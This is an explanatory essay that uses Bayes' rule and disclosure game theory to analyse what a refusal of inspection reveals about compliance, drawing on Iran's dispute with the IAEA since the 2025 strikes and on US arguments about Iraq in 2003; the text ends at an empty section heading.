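# What a refusal to disclose reveals in verification: a game-theoretic analysis

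## What counts as a refusal and how evidence is weighed

Verification means checking whether a party to an agreement is keeping it, which is difficult when that party refuses access. Since June 2025, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, have sought access to the Iranian nuclear sites that Israel and the United States bombed that month, and Iran has refused. People in arms control, law and game theory have long asked what an outsider may conclude from such a refusal, and they disagree.

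In the Iranian case the refusal carries unusual weight because so little other evidence is left. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran's last known stockpile included 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has said that this could make as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that it does not mean Iran has one. Inspectors should normally verify such material every month, but they have not done so since the strikes. Satellite images show regular activity at the bombed enrichment sites, but the inspectors do not know what it is, according to *Iran Seen Carrying Out Activity at Bombed Nuclear Sites* (Bloomberg Government, 2026).

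### The parties

*Verification in all its aspects* (2007), a report by a panel of government experts published through the United Nations, defines verification as collecting, collating and analysing information to judge whether a party is complying with its obligations. It notes that an international body may do the checking while the states in the agreement make the final judgement on compliance.

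Iran is the inspected party in this case, the one asked to show that it complies. The verifier checks compliance and forms a judgement. Here it is the IAEA; in other cases it is a treaty partner or a regulator. An accuser alleges a violation and demands disclosure, and may have aims beyond learning the truth. The United States, Britain, France and Germany took this role when they accused Iran of "stonewalling" before the agency's 35-nation board (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). The audience is the third parties whose opinion of the dispute matters. Grossi addressed one in October 2026 when he told the UN Security Council that access was "Iran's legal obligation" (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). One government can hold several of these roles at once. The United States is an accuser, a member of the audience on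 the Security Council, and one of the two countries that did the bombing.

An inspected party is either compliant or violating, and outsiders cannot see which. "Violating" here means a hidden breach, such as diverting nuclear material from peaceful use to weapons or unknown purposes. This is narrower than non-compliance, which the IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as a state's violation of its obligations under its safeguards agreement, the contract that gives inspectors their rights. Shutting inspectors out can itself breach that agreement, and outsiders can see that breach directly. The IAEA board had already found Iran in non-compliance in June 2025, but outsiders still cannot see whether Iran has diverted nuclear material.

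### Refusal, delay, partial access and inability

A refusal is a party's decision to decline a specific request for access or data that it could have met. If rubble or unexploded bombs make a site unreachable, the country has not refused, and the lack of access is not evidence of guilt or innocence, because inspectors would be kept out in either case.

Iran has come close to claiming that it is unable to comply. In a February 2026 letter, it called normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", as Newsday reported. The four accusing governments reject this in a joint statement to the board, the UK government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026). They grant that safety concerns have affected inspections, but cite the IAEA's position that no technical or nuclear safety reason now keeps inspectors away.

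One practical test is whether the party offers a substitute. Under the standard safeguards agreement, a state that thinks unusual circumstances require extended limits on access must promptly work out arrangements with the IAEA that still let the agency do its job. The Additional Protocol, which Iran does not apply, is a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors wider rights. Under it, a state that cannot open a location should make every reasonable effort to satisfy the inspectors by other means or at adjacent places. The IAEA has asked Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" for the inspectors' return.

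The terms a party sets are also informative. According to the Russian state outlet Sputnik, in *Iran Refuses IAEA Inspections Until Attacks on Nuclear Facilities Are Condemned* (2026), Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said in late November 2026 that there would be no inspections while the IAEA refused to condemn the attacks. A condemnation would not remove physical obstacles such as rubble, so a state that makes access depend on one implies that it could grant access.

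Delay is harder to classify. Iran also says that it will resume full safeguards "as soon as the relevant legal and actual conditions permit it", but gives no date. The UN panel observed that inspections work only if inspectors arrive before all signs of a violation have gone. This suggests that a delay becomes a refusal once inspectors would arrive too late to answer the question. A year and a half is a long delay for material that inspectors should see monthly.

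Partial access calls for a similar judgement. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors visit, at least once, each facility that the strikes had not affected. In the quarter before the November board meeting, they inspected only the Bushehr power plant, which runs on Russian uranium enriched to 4.5%. A visit to Bushehr is cooperation, but it cannot show where the uranium enriched to 60% went. Partial access can be adequate when the IAEA and a state agree on "managed access", which shields commercial secrets or sensitive designs, provided that inspectors can still establish that no undeclared nuclear material or activity is present.

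Agreements differ in how much freedom they give a party to refuse. The UN panel contrasted the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for short-notice inspections anywhere without a right of refusal, with the IAEA's special inspections of undeclared sites, which in practice need the state's consent. A party that declines an optional request has still refused, but has not necessarily breached the agreement.

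Official practice treats refusal as grounds for suspicion but not as proof. The IAEA lists denial of access as a possible "anomaly", a condition that might result from diversion or that prevents the agency from reaching a conclusion. The United Nations panel warned that suspicions might arise from a state's "partial, reluctant involvement" in verification, but neither body quantifies the suspicion.

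### Bayes' rule

Probability theory has a standard way to supply one. Start with the prior, the probability of a violation given everything known before the refusal: past conduct, earlier inspections, intelligence, satellite pictures. Express it as odds, the chance of a violation divided by the chance of compliance. Then multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more often violating parties refuse than compliant ones do:

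posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

likelihood ratio = (share of violating parties that refuse) ÷ (share of compliant parties that refuse)

Converting the result back into a probability gives the posterior, which is the chance of a violation given the refusal. This is Bayes' rule in odds form.

Suppose the prior probability that a party is violating is 20%, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If violating parties refuse 90% of the time and compliant parties 30%, the likelihood ratio for a refusal is 3. The posterior odds are then 0.75, and the posterior probability is 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or about 43%. Counts give the same result. Among 1,000 inspected parties, 180 of the 200 violating parties and 240 of the 800 compliant parties refuse, so 180 of the 420 refusals come from violators.

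If compliant parties refuse only 3% of the time and everything else stays the same, including the violators' behavior, compliant parties produce 24 refusals instead of 240. The likelihood ratio then rises to 30 and the posterior to about 88%.

| Compliant parties that refuse | Likelihood ratio | Probability of violation after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 30 | 88% |
| 10% | 9 | 69% |
| 30% | 3 | 43% |
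| 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
| 90% | 1 | 20% |

In the bottom row a refusal is worthless as evidence. Inability has the same effect, since it stops both kinds of party equally often.

The rate at which violators refuse matters much less, provided everyone agrees it is high. Raising it from 90% to 100%, with compliant parties at 30%, increases the posterior probability of a violation only from 43% to 45%. (The rate need not be 100%, because a violator may gamble on getting through an inspection. When the IAEA samples nuclear material, it commonly plans for a detection probability of 20%, 50% or 90%.) So the dispute over what a refusal shows is mostly about how often compliant parties refuse.

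Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that holding Iran responsible for the disruption would reverse cause and effect, according to the state broadcaster PressTV in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). In terms of the likelihood ratio, he is claiming that a compliant country under bombardment and threat would also refuse. When the four governments answer that there is no technical obstacle, they imply that a compliant country would have admitted inspectors by now. The relevant rate is how often compliant parties in Iran's position would refuse, which a figure from peacetime inspections elsewhere would not settle.

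Observers can also agree on the likelihood ratio and still reach different conclusions. A ratio of 3 moves someone who began at 5% to about 14%, and someone who began at 50% to 75%. The IAEA and Western governments say that Iran had an organised weapons programme until 2003, while Iran insists that its programme has always been peaceful. People who start from those two accounts will still disagree after one refusal.

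The rule also implies that if a refusal raises the probability of a violation, consent must lower it, even before an inspector has seen anything. Accusers tend to neglect this. In the first version of the example, 580 parties agree to inspection and 20 of them are violating, so the probability of a violation after consent is about 3%. The probabilities after refusal (43%) and consent (3%), weighted by how often each answer occurs, average to the original 20%. Anyone who would have dismissed Iran's consent as a trick therefore cannot also treat its refusal as strong evidence.

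### Why the rates depend on the reader

Governments and companies care a great deal about how others will interpret a refusal, and they take this into account when deciding whether to refuse. The 30% therefore can't simply be looked up like the false-positive rate of a blood test, where the sample is unaffected by how the doctor will read the result.

Suppose a verifier makes it known that it will treat any refusal as close to proof of a violation. Some compliant parties that would have refused inspection to protect a minor secret now allow it, because suspicion would harm them more than revealing the secret. The refusal rate among compliant parties falls, say from 30% to 10%, and a refusal becomes stronger evidence of a violation. A lenient verifier has the opposite effect. The way a verifier interprets refusals therefore changes how often parties refuse, which in turn changes how refusals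 should be interpreted. This means a refusal rate observed under one policy cannot simply be applied to another.

Game theory is the study of choices that depend on one another. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus and Zamir, 1995) traces its use in inspection to arms control analysis in the 1960s and presents the problem as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing, with an added opponent who knows about the test and acts accordingly. It also covers the case where the inspector moves first by announcing a strategy and committing to it.

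A party's type is its hidden condition, here compliant or violating, which the party knows and the verifier does not. An equilibrium is a set of strategies and beliefs in which no one gains by acting differently and the beliefs fit the behaviour. If the verifier puts the chance of a violation at 43% after a refusal, and that degree of suspicion leads exactly 30% of compliant parties and 90% of violating ones to refuse, the belief fits the behaviour and the situation can last. If the verifier puts the chance at 88% while compliant parties still refuse 30% of the time, the belief is wrong, and either the belief or the behaviour has to change. The same group may have more than one equilibrium, depending on what the parties have to protect.

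In a separating equilibrium, violating parties refuse and compliant ones consent, so a refusal shows that the party is in violation. In a pooling equilibrium, both types act alike. If both always refuse, the posterior stays at the 20% prior. If both always consent, a refusal has probability zero, and Bayes' rule can't be applied to one because it would require dividing zero by zero. The theorist must then assume what belief an unexpected refusal would produce. In partial pooling, which probably describes most real disputes, the types act alike only in part, as in the 90% and 30% example.

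There are four competing views on how to interpret a refusal to disclose. The first is that compliant parties have every reason to prove their innocence, so silence comes mainly from violators, an argument economists call unraveling. The second is that innocent parties have secrets too, and many will refuse because disclosure would harm them too much. The third is that an accuser may frame a demand so that any party would refuse it, then use the refusal to sway an audience. The fourth is that a rule fixed in advance should limit what anyone may infer from silence, however suspicious it looks in a particular case.

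## The case that silence signals a violation

The first view is that a party with nothing to hide would show it. Condoleezza Rice, then President George W. Bush's national security adviser, made this argument in *Why We Know Iraq is Lying* (2003). Eleven weeks earlier, the UN Security Council had unanimously passed Resolution 1441, which demanded that Iraq disclose and give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes.

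Rice began with countries that had already disarmed. In Rice's account, such countries lead inspectors to weapons sites and answer questions before anyone asks them. South Africa decided in 1989 to dismantle its secret nuclear arsenal. It later gave the IAEA thousands of documents and access to all its nuclear facilities, including defunct ones, and to the people who had worked there. Kazakhstan revealed a ton of highly enriched uranium and asked the United States to take it away.

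Rice argued that Iraq was behaving in the opposite way. Its 12,200-page declaration did not account for more than two tons of raw material for anthrax and other biological weapons. Its list of weapons personnel stopped at 1991, although the UN had established that the programmes continued after that. Scientists gave interviews only with government agents present. Rice concluded that Iraq was "a nation with something to hide". In a speech the same day, carried in *Iraq Is Still Unwilling to Disarm, Wolfowitz Says* (2003), Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defence secretary, said that if Iraq chose to disarm, "we would know it".

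Some of Rice's evidence was direct. Inspectors had just found 12 chemical warheads that Iraq had not declared, which would count against Iraq however well it cooperated otherwise. The rest of Rice's case infers a violation from what Iraq withheld, and that inference depends on compliant states rarely withholding anything. Rice's examples cannot show how often compliant states refuse to disclose, because a state that disarmed quietly and kept inspectors out would never have made the list. Outsiders know about South Africa's disarmament, for example, largely because it opened its records. The inference therefore requires a separate reason to expect compliant states to disclose, and economists had worked one out for sellers and buyers.

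### How silence unravels

*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) credits the result to Viscusi (1978), Grossman and Hart (1980), Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981). *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the simplest illustration. A seller offers a closed box that could hold up to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says nothing, a buyer can conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said "at least three". By the same reasoning, a buyer who hears "at least six" can conclude that the box holds exactly six.

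In verification, the inspected party takes the seller's place. Suppose its hidden breach is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 units, where a unit might be one bomb's worth of missing uranium and 0 means the party is compliant. All five are equally likely. The party knows its own number and can either prove it or stay silent. The verifier then imposes a punishment equal to the breach it expects.

If everyone stays silent, the verifier expects the average breach of 2. Parties with a breach of 0 or 1 do better by proving it, so they disclose, while a party with 2 is indifferent. Once they disclose, the average among the silent rises to 3, and the party with 2 has a reason to disclose as well. That raises the average to 3.5, so the party with 3 discloses too.

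| Breaches among the silent | Average | Who gains by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 | 2 | 0 and 1 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 3, 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | no one |

The parties do not have to act out these steps of reasoning one at a time. In equilibrium, the verifier treats silence as a breach of 4, and every party with a breach below 4 discloses at once. A party with a breach of 4 receives the same punishment whether it discloses or stays silent.

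So compliant parties never refuse. The likelihood ratio for a refusal is then infinite, which means a refusal proves a violation. Less intuitively, the model also implies that most violators confess. A party with a breach of 1 would rather be punished for 1 than for 4.

The verifier's initial suspicion hardly matters. Suppose that 96% of parties are compliant and that breaches of 1, 2, 3 and 4 units each have a probability of 1%. The average breach is only 0.1, but a compliant party would still rather be judged at 0 than at 0.1, so it discloses. The average among the rest is 2.5, so parties with breaches of 1 and 2 disclose, then those with 3, and again only those with 4 stay silent. People with different priors therefore reach the same conclusion after a refusal, provided that each of them thought a violation possible, whereas they still disagreed when the likelihood ratio was 3.

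Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proves the result without going through the rounds. Translated from salesmen to inspected parties, the proof has three lines:

judged breach ≤ true breach, for every party

average judged breach = average true breach

therefore judged breach = true breach, for every party

The first line holds because any party that expects too harsh a judgement can prove the truth instead. The second holds because a verifier who follows Bayes' rule is right on average. If the verifier judges nobody too harshly and is right on average, it cannot judge anyone too leniently. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds only very unfavourable information, an attitude Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism".

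Grossman thought the result fairly obvious when many sellers compete, since the good ones will want to stand out, but he found it remarkable that it also holds for a monopolist. This matters for arms control because a verifier often faces a single state and has no similar states to compare it with. The verifier needs only to ask what this state could have shown if its breach were smaller.

The same scepticism applies to partial disclosure. Milgrom considers a buyer who can take in only a limited number of facts. In the equilibrium he describes, the salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the unreported ones are no better than the worst one reported. Likewise, an inspectorate that has time to visit only ten sites, all chosen by the host, should assume that the other sites are no cleaner than the worst of the ten.

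### What the theorem assumes

The first assumption is that disclosure harms a party only by revealing the size of its breach. In an inspection, this means the inspectors learn nothing else of value, such as missile designs or locations that an enemy could bomb. The argument still mostly holds if disclosure does a little additional harm. Since the verifier treats silence as a breach of 4, a compliant party avoids 4 units of punishment by disclosing, while a party with a breach of 3 avoids only 1. If the additional harm is the same for everyone, the worst violators go silent first as it increases and compliant parties go silent last, though in models with greater harm, compliant parties can stay silent too.

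The argument also requires that parties cannot fake evidence. Milgrom's salesman may conceal data but may not misreport them. If violators can forge proof of compliance, the verifier will discount genuine proof too, so a compliant party gains less from offering it. Inspectors come closest to evidence that can't be faked when they take samples themselves and control the seals and cameras. A written declaration is much weaker evidence. Rice, for example, accused Iraq of copying long passages of UN reports into its declaration and editing out the criticism.

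The verifier also has to know that the party holds the evidence. Grossman's buyers know that the seller has counted the apples. Milgrom goes further and assumes that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". This condition is probably the hardest to meet in weapons inspections. Rice complained that Iraq had provided no documents to support its claim to have destroyed its stocks of VX, a nerve agent. That counts against Iraq only if such documents existed. Inspectors could not distinguish a state that was withholding its records from one that had destroyed the agent and kept no records to disclose.

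The party must also know that the verifier will punish a larger breach more severely, and the verifier must know that the party wants to look compliant. The second assumption usually seems safe, but some states want their enemies to think they are armed.

Finally, the verifier must reason through the whole chain, and the party must expect it to. Jin and colleagues found that people in the laboratory are often less sceptical of silence than the theory requires. But silence can signal a violation even without the whole chain. Suppose the verifier stops at the first step and treats silence as a breach of 2. Parties with breaches of 3 and 4 then stay silent, and the verifier underestimates how bad they are. A compliant party still discloses because it prefers 0 to 2, so all the silent parties are violators. Compliant parties would lose their reason to disclose only if the verifier treated silence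 as compliance.

The example also assumes that the verifier rewards good news. *From Design to Disclosure* (Ali, Kleiner and Zhang, 2024) studies cases where it does not. A buyer who proves to a monopolist exactly how much a product is worth to them gains nothing, because the monopolist then charges that amount. The paper shows that full disclosure is only one of many equilibria in such settings, and that others involve partial disclosure or none. The equivalent in verification is a government that would keep its sanctions in place whatever the inspectors found. A compliant state facing that government has no reason to admit inspectors, so its refusal is poor evidence of a violation. Anyone who wants to draw conclusions from silence therefore has to make it credible that proof of compliance would bring relief.

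### How much a sceptical verifier needs to know

Milgrom and Roberts (1985) found in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* that competition between interested parties, usually believed to bring out the truth, may be unnecessary if the decision maker is strategically sophisticated, knows the interested party's preferences and is well informed about the relevant variables. A decision maker who lacks these advantages cannot generally rely on competition to make up for them. Competition does help when the parties' interests are sufficiently opposed, since each then has a reason to reveal what the other leaves out.

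For a verifier, being well informed means knowing what to ask about. The IAEA knows the size of Iran's last recorded uranium stockpile, so it can tell that an account of this material is missing. It cannot notice silence about a facility it does not suspect, because it has not thought to ask. An accuser with its own intelligence can help in such a case, since its interests run against the inspected party's and it will readily report the facility.

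*Certifiable Pre-Play Communication* (Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet, 2014) gives a more general condition for full disclosure, which also covers parties that do not all want to look innocent. It uses a graph with an arrow from one type of party to another if the first would gain from the verifier mistaking it for the second. In the five-party example, every arrow runs from a larger breach to a smaller one. The worst-case type in a group is one that no other member wants to pass for, so no arrow from inside the group points to it. Among the five parties, it is the one with a breach of 4.

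Full disclosure requires two conditions. First, every possible statement, including silence, must have a worst-case type among the parties that could truthfully make it, so that the verifier can attribute the statement to that type. Second, each type must be able to make a truthful statement that no party wishing to pass for it could truthfully make. When both conditions hold, there is an equilibrium in which everyone discloses and the verifier attributes any unexpected statement to a single type. Milgrom's result for the salesman is stronger because every equilibrium in that case involves full disclosure. If the arrows never form a loop, the first condition holds automatically and only the second, about evidence, must still be met.

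The evidence condition is hardest for a compliant party to meet. A party with a breach of 3 needs to prove only that its breach is at most 3, since parties with smaller breaches don't want to be mistaken for it. A compliant party has to prove that its breach is zero, which may mean showing that there is no hidden site anywhere in the country. Suppose inspectors can never prove more than that a breach is at most 1. Parties with breaches of 0 and 1 then offer the same proof, and the verifier expects a breach of 0.5 from each. The compliant party can't fully clear itself, but it still does far better by cooperating than by staying silent, which the verifier continues to treat as a breach of 4. Imprecise inspections therefore reduce what the verifier can learn from consent more than what it can learn from refusal.

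Loops are a more serious problem. If an unarmed state wants to look armed and an armed state wants to look unarmed, the verifier has no worst case to which it can attribute silence. Hagenbach and colleagues work through a similar case, in which a decision maker chooses between two policies without knowing which one an informed adviser secretly prefers. Full disclosure occurs only if the decision maker can answer silence with a third option that the adviser likes less than either policy, and is willing to choose that option when it has no idea which policy is better. For a verifier, the third option might be sanctions that hurt armed and unarmed states alike. The threat fails if the verifier would not want to impose the sanctions while unsure whether the state was armed.

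### When the party already owes an answer

Resolution 1441 had ordered Iraq to open up, so Rice's case did not rest only on the claim that an innocent Iraq would have chosen to. In a briefing included in the White House's *Denial and Deception* (2003), the press secretary, Ari Fleischer, said that Saddam Hussein was obliged to show the inspectors that he was disarming, and that they were not there to disarm him.

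Grossman asked what a law compelling sellers to disclose would add to a law against lying. In the pure theorem, where disclosure is free, it would add nothing because sellers disclose anyway. A duty to disclose matters when the theorem's assumptions hold only approximately, and it makes a refusal stronger evidence of a violation in several ways.

An agreement that requires disclosure can penalize refusal itself. A compliant party with a minor secret may accept suspicion to protect it, but is less likely to accept a penalty as well. A violator with a large breach may still prefer the penalty to discovery. The penalty therefore discourages refusal more among compliant parties than among serious violators. In the earlier example, a fall in the compliant refusal rate from 30% to 10% raised the probability of a violation after a refusal from 43% to 69%.

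A duty to keep records can also settle whether the party holds the evidence. If an agreement requires a state to keep records of its nuclear material, a state that says it has none admits that it broke a rule, though not that it diverted any material. This helps only if the duty came first, because a state ordered to account for material it destroyed years earlier cannot produce documents it does not have.

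Governments also choose whether to join a treaty, so one that knows inspections would expose vital secrets can stay out or bargain for protection, such as managed access. Signing shows that a government thought the terms were acceptable, so if it later calls the same terms intolerable, some change in circumstances should explain why. This argument is weaker for Iraq in 2003, because the Security Council had imposed the terms of Resolution 1441 and Iraq could not stay out to protect its secrets.

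## The case that innocent parties also stay silent

A compliant party may stay silent because disclosure would harm it more than suspicion does, or because it has no proof to offer. The unraveling argument assumes that neither is the case. In the 1980s, economists trying to explain why companies withhold so much from their investors built models that allowed for these possibilities. In those models, silence is still a bad sign, but it doesn't prove the worst. Later work found that how bad a sign it is can depend on what everyone expects silence to mean.

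### When disclosure has a price

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) modelled disclosure as costly. Verrecchia had in mind information that competitors, employees or others could use against a company. Zhu (2015), in *Discretionary Disclosure*, explains that investors then cannot tell whether a silent company's news is bad, or good but not good enough to justify the cost of publishing it.

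To see this in verification, give each inspected party a compliance record between 0, the worst, and 1, which is spotless, with all values equally likely. A party can prove its record at a cost of c, or it can stay silent and let the verifier judge it by the average record of the silent parties. If every party below a threshold T stays silent, that average is T/2. A party exactly at the threshold does equally well either way, which fixes the threshold:

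T − c = T/2, so T = 2c

Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, gives the general form of this condition.

If c is 0.1, parties disclose only when their record is above 0.2, and the verifier assumes that silent parties have a record of 0.1. A party with a record of 0.15 would be left with only 0.05 after subtracting c, so it stays silent even though its record is better than the verifier assumes. One party in five stays silent. The verifier judges these parties correctly on average, but underrates those with records above 0.1 and overrates those below it.

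Spotless parties still disclose, because disclosing gives them 0.9 and silence gives them 0.1. As the cost c rises, they are the last to go silent, and they do so only when c reaches 0.5 and nobody discloses. Spotless parties can stay silent while others disclose only if parties differ in something besides their records.

Zhu adds that the cost may fall over time, which would lead a company to later publish information it once withheld. A state that delays an inspection until the weapon design it is protecting is obsolete would fit this pattern, so some delays have an innocent explanation.

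### When a party may have nothing to show

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why managers withhold information even when releasing it would not affect their company's future earnings. One answer is that some managers have no information and cannot prove it. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this idea. Investors cannot distinguish a manager who knows nothing from one who is hiding bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without being identified.

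Outsiders often cannot tell this inability from a refusal, as with Iraq's missing paperwork on VX.

Suppose that disclosure is free but a quarter of parties have no evidence, whatever their record. The average record in this group is 0.5. The other parties disclose if their record is above a threshold T, which must equal the average record of everyone who is silent:

T = (0.25 × 0.5 + 0.75 × T × T/2) ÷ (0.25 + 0.75 × T)

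This simplifies to 3T² + 2T − 1 = 0, whose positive solution is T = 1/3. Among 1,200 parties, 300 have no evidence to show. Of the 900 that have evidence, 300 have records below 1/3 and hide them. The verifier therefore faces 600 silent parties, of which the 300 without evidence average 1/2 and the 300 hiding it average 1/6. Because the verifier can't tell the two groups apart, it judges them all at 1/3, which is below the average for the parties without evidence.

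Even when only a few parties have no evidence to disclose, many more can stay silent to hide what they have. In this example, if a share p of parties has no evidence, the total share that stays silent is the square root of p. If 1% of parties have no evidence, 10% stay silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding something. Records do sometimes get lost, but a verifier should expect many more parties to claim a loss than have actually had one.

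Jung and Kwon also showed how to identify some of the managers who withhold information. If investors learn of bad news from another source, and the managers then release information showing that things are not as bad as feared, the managers evidently had that information all along. Likewise, a state that says it kept no records, and then produces them when an accuser alleges something worse, has shown that it was withholding them, but not that it was violating the agreement.

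Smith argues that the right model depends on the setting. When managers clearly have the information, as they often do, a disclosure cost better explains their silence. Outsiders do not know when a company running a drug trial gets its results, so the company may be silent because it has none yet. In arms control, a government that keeps inspectors out of a building it controls could obviously let them in, so any innocent explanation has to involve a disclosure cost. Lack of evidence is a more plausible explanation when inspectors want documents about something that happened years ago.

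### The secrecy example

Compliant parties differ in how much they would lose by disclosing. One may risk only embarrassment by letting inspectors in, while another would reveal a design that took decades to develop. The verifier usually can't tell which it is facing.

As before, 20% of parties are violating, and they always refuse to disclose. A party that refuses loses m, the probability the verifier then assigns to its being in violation, so it loses 1 if the verifier is certain of its guilt. A compliant party that discloses clears itself completely but incurs a loss from disclosing. This loss is uniformly distributed between 0 and C across compliant parties, and each party knows only its own.

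A compliant party refuses when its disclosure cost is greater than m. The share of compliant parties that refuse is therefore 1 − m/C, or zero if m is greater than C. Bayes' rule then gives the belief that fits this behaviour:

m = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × (1 − m/C))

The unknown m appears on both sides of the equation because the belief and the refusals depend on each other. Any m that satisfies the equation is an equilibrium.

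| Largest disclosure cost (C) | Compliant parties that refuse | Probability of violation after a refusal (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.8 | 65%, 10% or 0% | 28%, 72% or 100% |
| 1 | 75% or 0% | 25% or 100% |
| 2 | 89% | 22% |

When C is 0.5, revealing a secret harms a compliant party at most half as much as having the verifier certain of its guilt. Every compliant party therefore discloses, and a refusal proves a violation, as in the unraveling theorem. When C is 2, half of the compliant parties would rather have the verifier certain of their guilt than disclose. Most compliant parties refuse, so a refusal raises the probability of a violation only from 20% to about 22%.

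When C is 1, there are two equilibria. In the first, everyone expects the verifier to treat a refusal as 25% likely to come from a violator. Out of 1,000 parties, the 200 violators and the 600 compliant parties with costs above 0.25 then refuse, so violators do make up 25% of refusals. In the second, everyone expects the verifier to treat a refusal as proof of a violation. All 800 compliant parties then disclose, so only the 200 violators refuse and a refusal does prove a violation.

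The parties, their secrets and the prior are the same in both cases, and nobody makes a mistake in either. A rational verifier can therefore treat the same refusal as almost no evidence of guilt in one case and as conclusive evidence in the other. Even an outsider who knows exactly how valuable the secrets are cannot tell what a refusal shows without also knowing how the parties expected the verifier to interpret it.

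When C is 1, a small drop in the verifier's belief is enough to undo the harsh equilibrium. If the belief falls from 100% to 95%, the 40 compliant parties with costs above 0.95 begin to refuse. A refusal then justifies a belief of only 83%, which leads more compliant parties to refuse, and the belief keeps falling until it reaches 25%. When C is 0.8, the harsh equilibrium survives a drop of that size because no compliant party has a cost above 0.8. In that case, beliefs that start below the 72% in the table fall to 28%, and beliefs that start above it rise to 100%.

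The prior also has a strong effect, though it hardly mattered in the unraveling model. With C still at 1, and taking the more lenient equilibrium where there are two, a refusal raises the probability of a violation from 20% to 25%, from 40% to 67%, and from 50% to 100%. A party that the verifier already suspects loses more by refusing, so more compliant parties disclose and a larger share of refusals comes from violators. The secrecy argument therefore gives less protection to a state with a bad history, even if its secrets are as valuable as other states'.

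Doubling the consequences of suspicion for every party has the same effect on refusals as halving C. Threatening heavier sanctions could therefore move a dispute from the bottom row of the table to the row above, where a refusal may be proof or may still mean very little.

Compliant parties have good reason to prefer the lenient equilibrium. When C is 1, the 800 compliant parties lose 175 in total under the lenient equilibrium and 400 under the harsh one, where they all give up their secrets to escape suspicion. Smith proves a similar result for companies facing a common disclosure cost: if there are two equilibria, no company is worse off in the one with less disclosure. Jovanovic goes further, concluding that markets produce more disclosure than is good for society and that governments should subsidise sales without disclosure, but warns that this depends on special features of the model,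 particularly the assumption that sellers cannot lie. A verifier would also put more weight on the benefit of harshness, which exposes all 200 violators in the secrecy example.

### Random costs as a general theory

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, showed that the older models are special cases of one in which each company knows its own disclosure cost but investors do not. If every company has the same cost, the result is Verrecchia's model. If each company's cost is either zero or infinite, the result is Dye's, because a company with an infinite cost stays silent just as a company with no evidence does. The secrecy example also fits this model, with costs spread between those extremes.

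Their first result is that full disclosure is possible even when it is costly, as long as no company would do worse by disclosing, after paying its cost, than by letting investors assume the worst. This corrects the common belief that disclosure costs by themselves prevent full disclosure. In the secrecy example, the condition is that C is at most 1, which is why the harsh equilibrium appears in the first three rows of the table and not in the fourth. Full disclosure can even be the only equilibrium with positive costs when extremely bad outcomes are common enough, because silence then makes investors fear something so bad that companies pay to rule it out. The same reasoning suggests that a compliant state should find it harder to stay silent about a possible nuclear weapon than about a minor breach.

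Several equilibria can also exist when the cost is the same for everyone and publicly known. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which disclosure costs 3 and companies come from two groups, one typically worth much more than the other. Investors may value a silent company at about 2.9, 3.7 or 5.8, and each value is consistent with the companies' behaviour. At the middle value, a higher cost oddly leads to more disclosure. The same happens at the tipping point in the secrecy example, where raising C from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the share of compliant parties that refuse from 10% to 4%.

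The three economists propose a test for choosing between equilibria. Suppose the harsh equilibrium holds with C at 1, and refusing parties can ask the verifier to put the chance of a violation at 25%. The 200 violators and the 600 compliant parties with costs above 0.25 would gain from this. Exactly 25% of these 800 parties are violating, so that figure is accurate and the verifier has a reason to accept it. Only the equilibrium with the most favourable interpretation of silence passes this test.

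That favours the inspected parties, because it lets them propose the interpretation. A verifier could announce beforehand that it will ignore such requests, and has an incentive to, because the harsh equilibrium exposes every violator. The question is then whether the parties believe the announcement. When C is 2, announcing a harsh interpretation cannot make it correct, because many compliant parties would refuse anyway.

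In *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (2026), the same economists consider investors who may misread what a company discloses. Such misreading can increase disclosure, because a borderline company that discloses may be mistaken for a better one. Small disclosure costs then keep no one silent, while larger ones produce two equilibria. So even a demonstrated disclosure cost does not establish whether an innocent party would have refused.

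*Random Disclosure Costs* also estimates disclosure costs from a sample of 19,060 company-years, in some of which managers published a forecast of the next year's earnings. The actual earnings always became public later, so the economists could compare companies that had published forecasts with those that had stayed silent. Measured in standard deviations of earnings per share, disclosure costs averaged 1.77, with a standard deviation of 4.04. With a spread that wide, about a third of companies would have negative costs, meaning that they gain from disclosing for reasons other than the immediate effect on their share price. This helps explain why many companies publish bad news. If they all faced the same positive cost, none would disclose news below a certain threshold.

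The most useful estimate for interpreting silence is that investors marked a silent company down by only 0.11 standard deviations, so silence in this market is only slightly bad news. The economists inferred the costs from the companies' choices by assuming that costs are unrelated to earnings. Without that assumption, the costs can't be determined from the data. Earnings forecasts are also voluntary and routine, so the estimate is little help in judging a state that turns away inspectors it has agreed to admit. It does show that outsiders can correctly draw only a weak conclusion from silence when the reasons for it vary widely.

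### When the verifier already knows something

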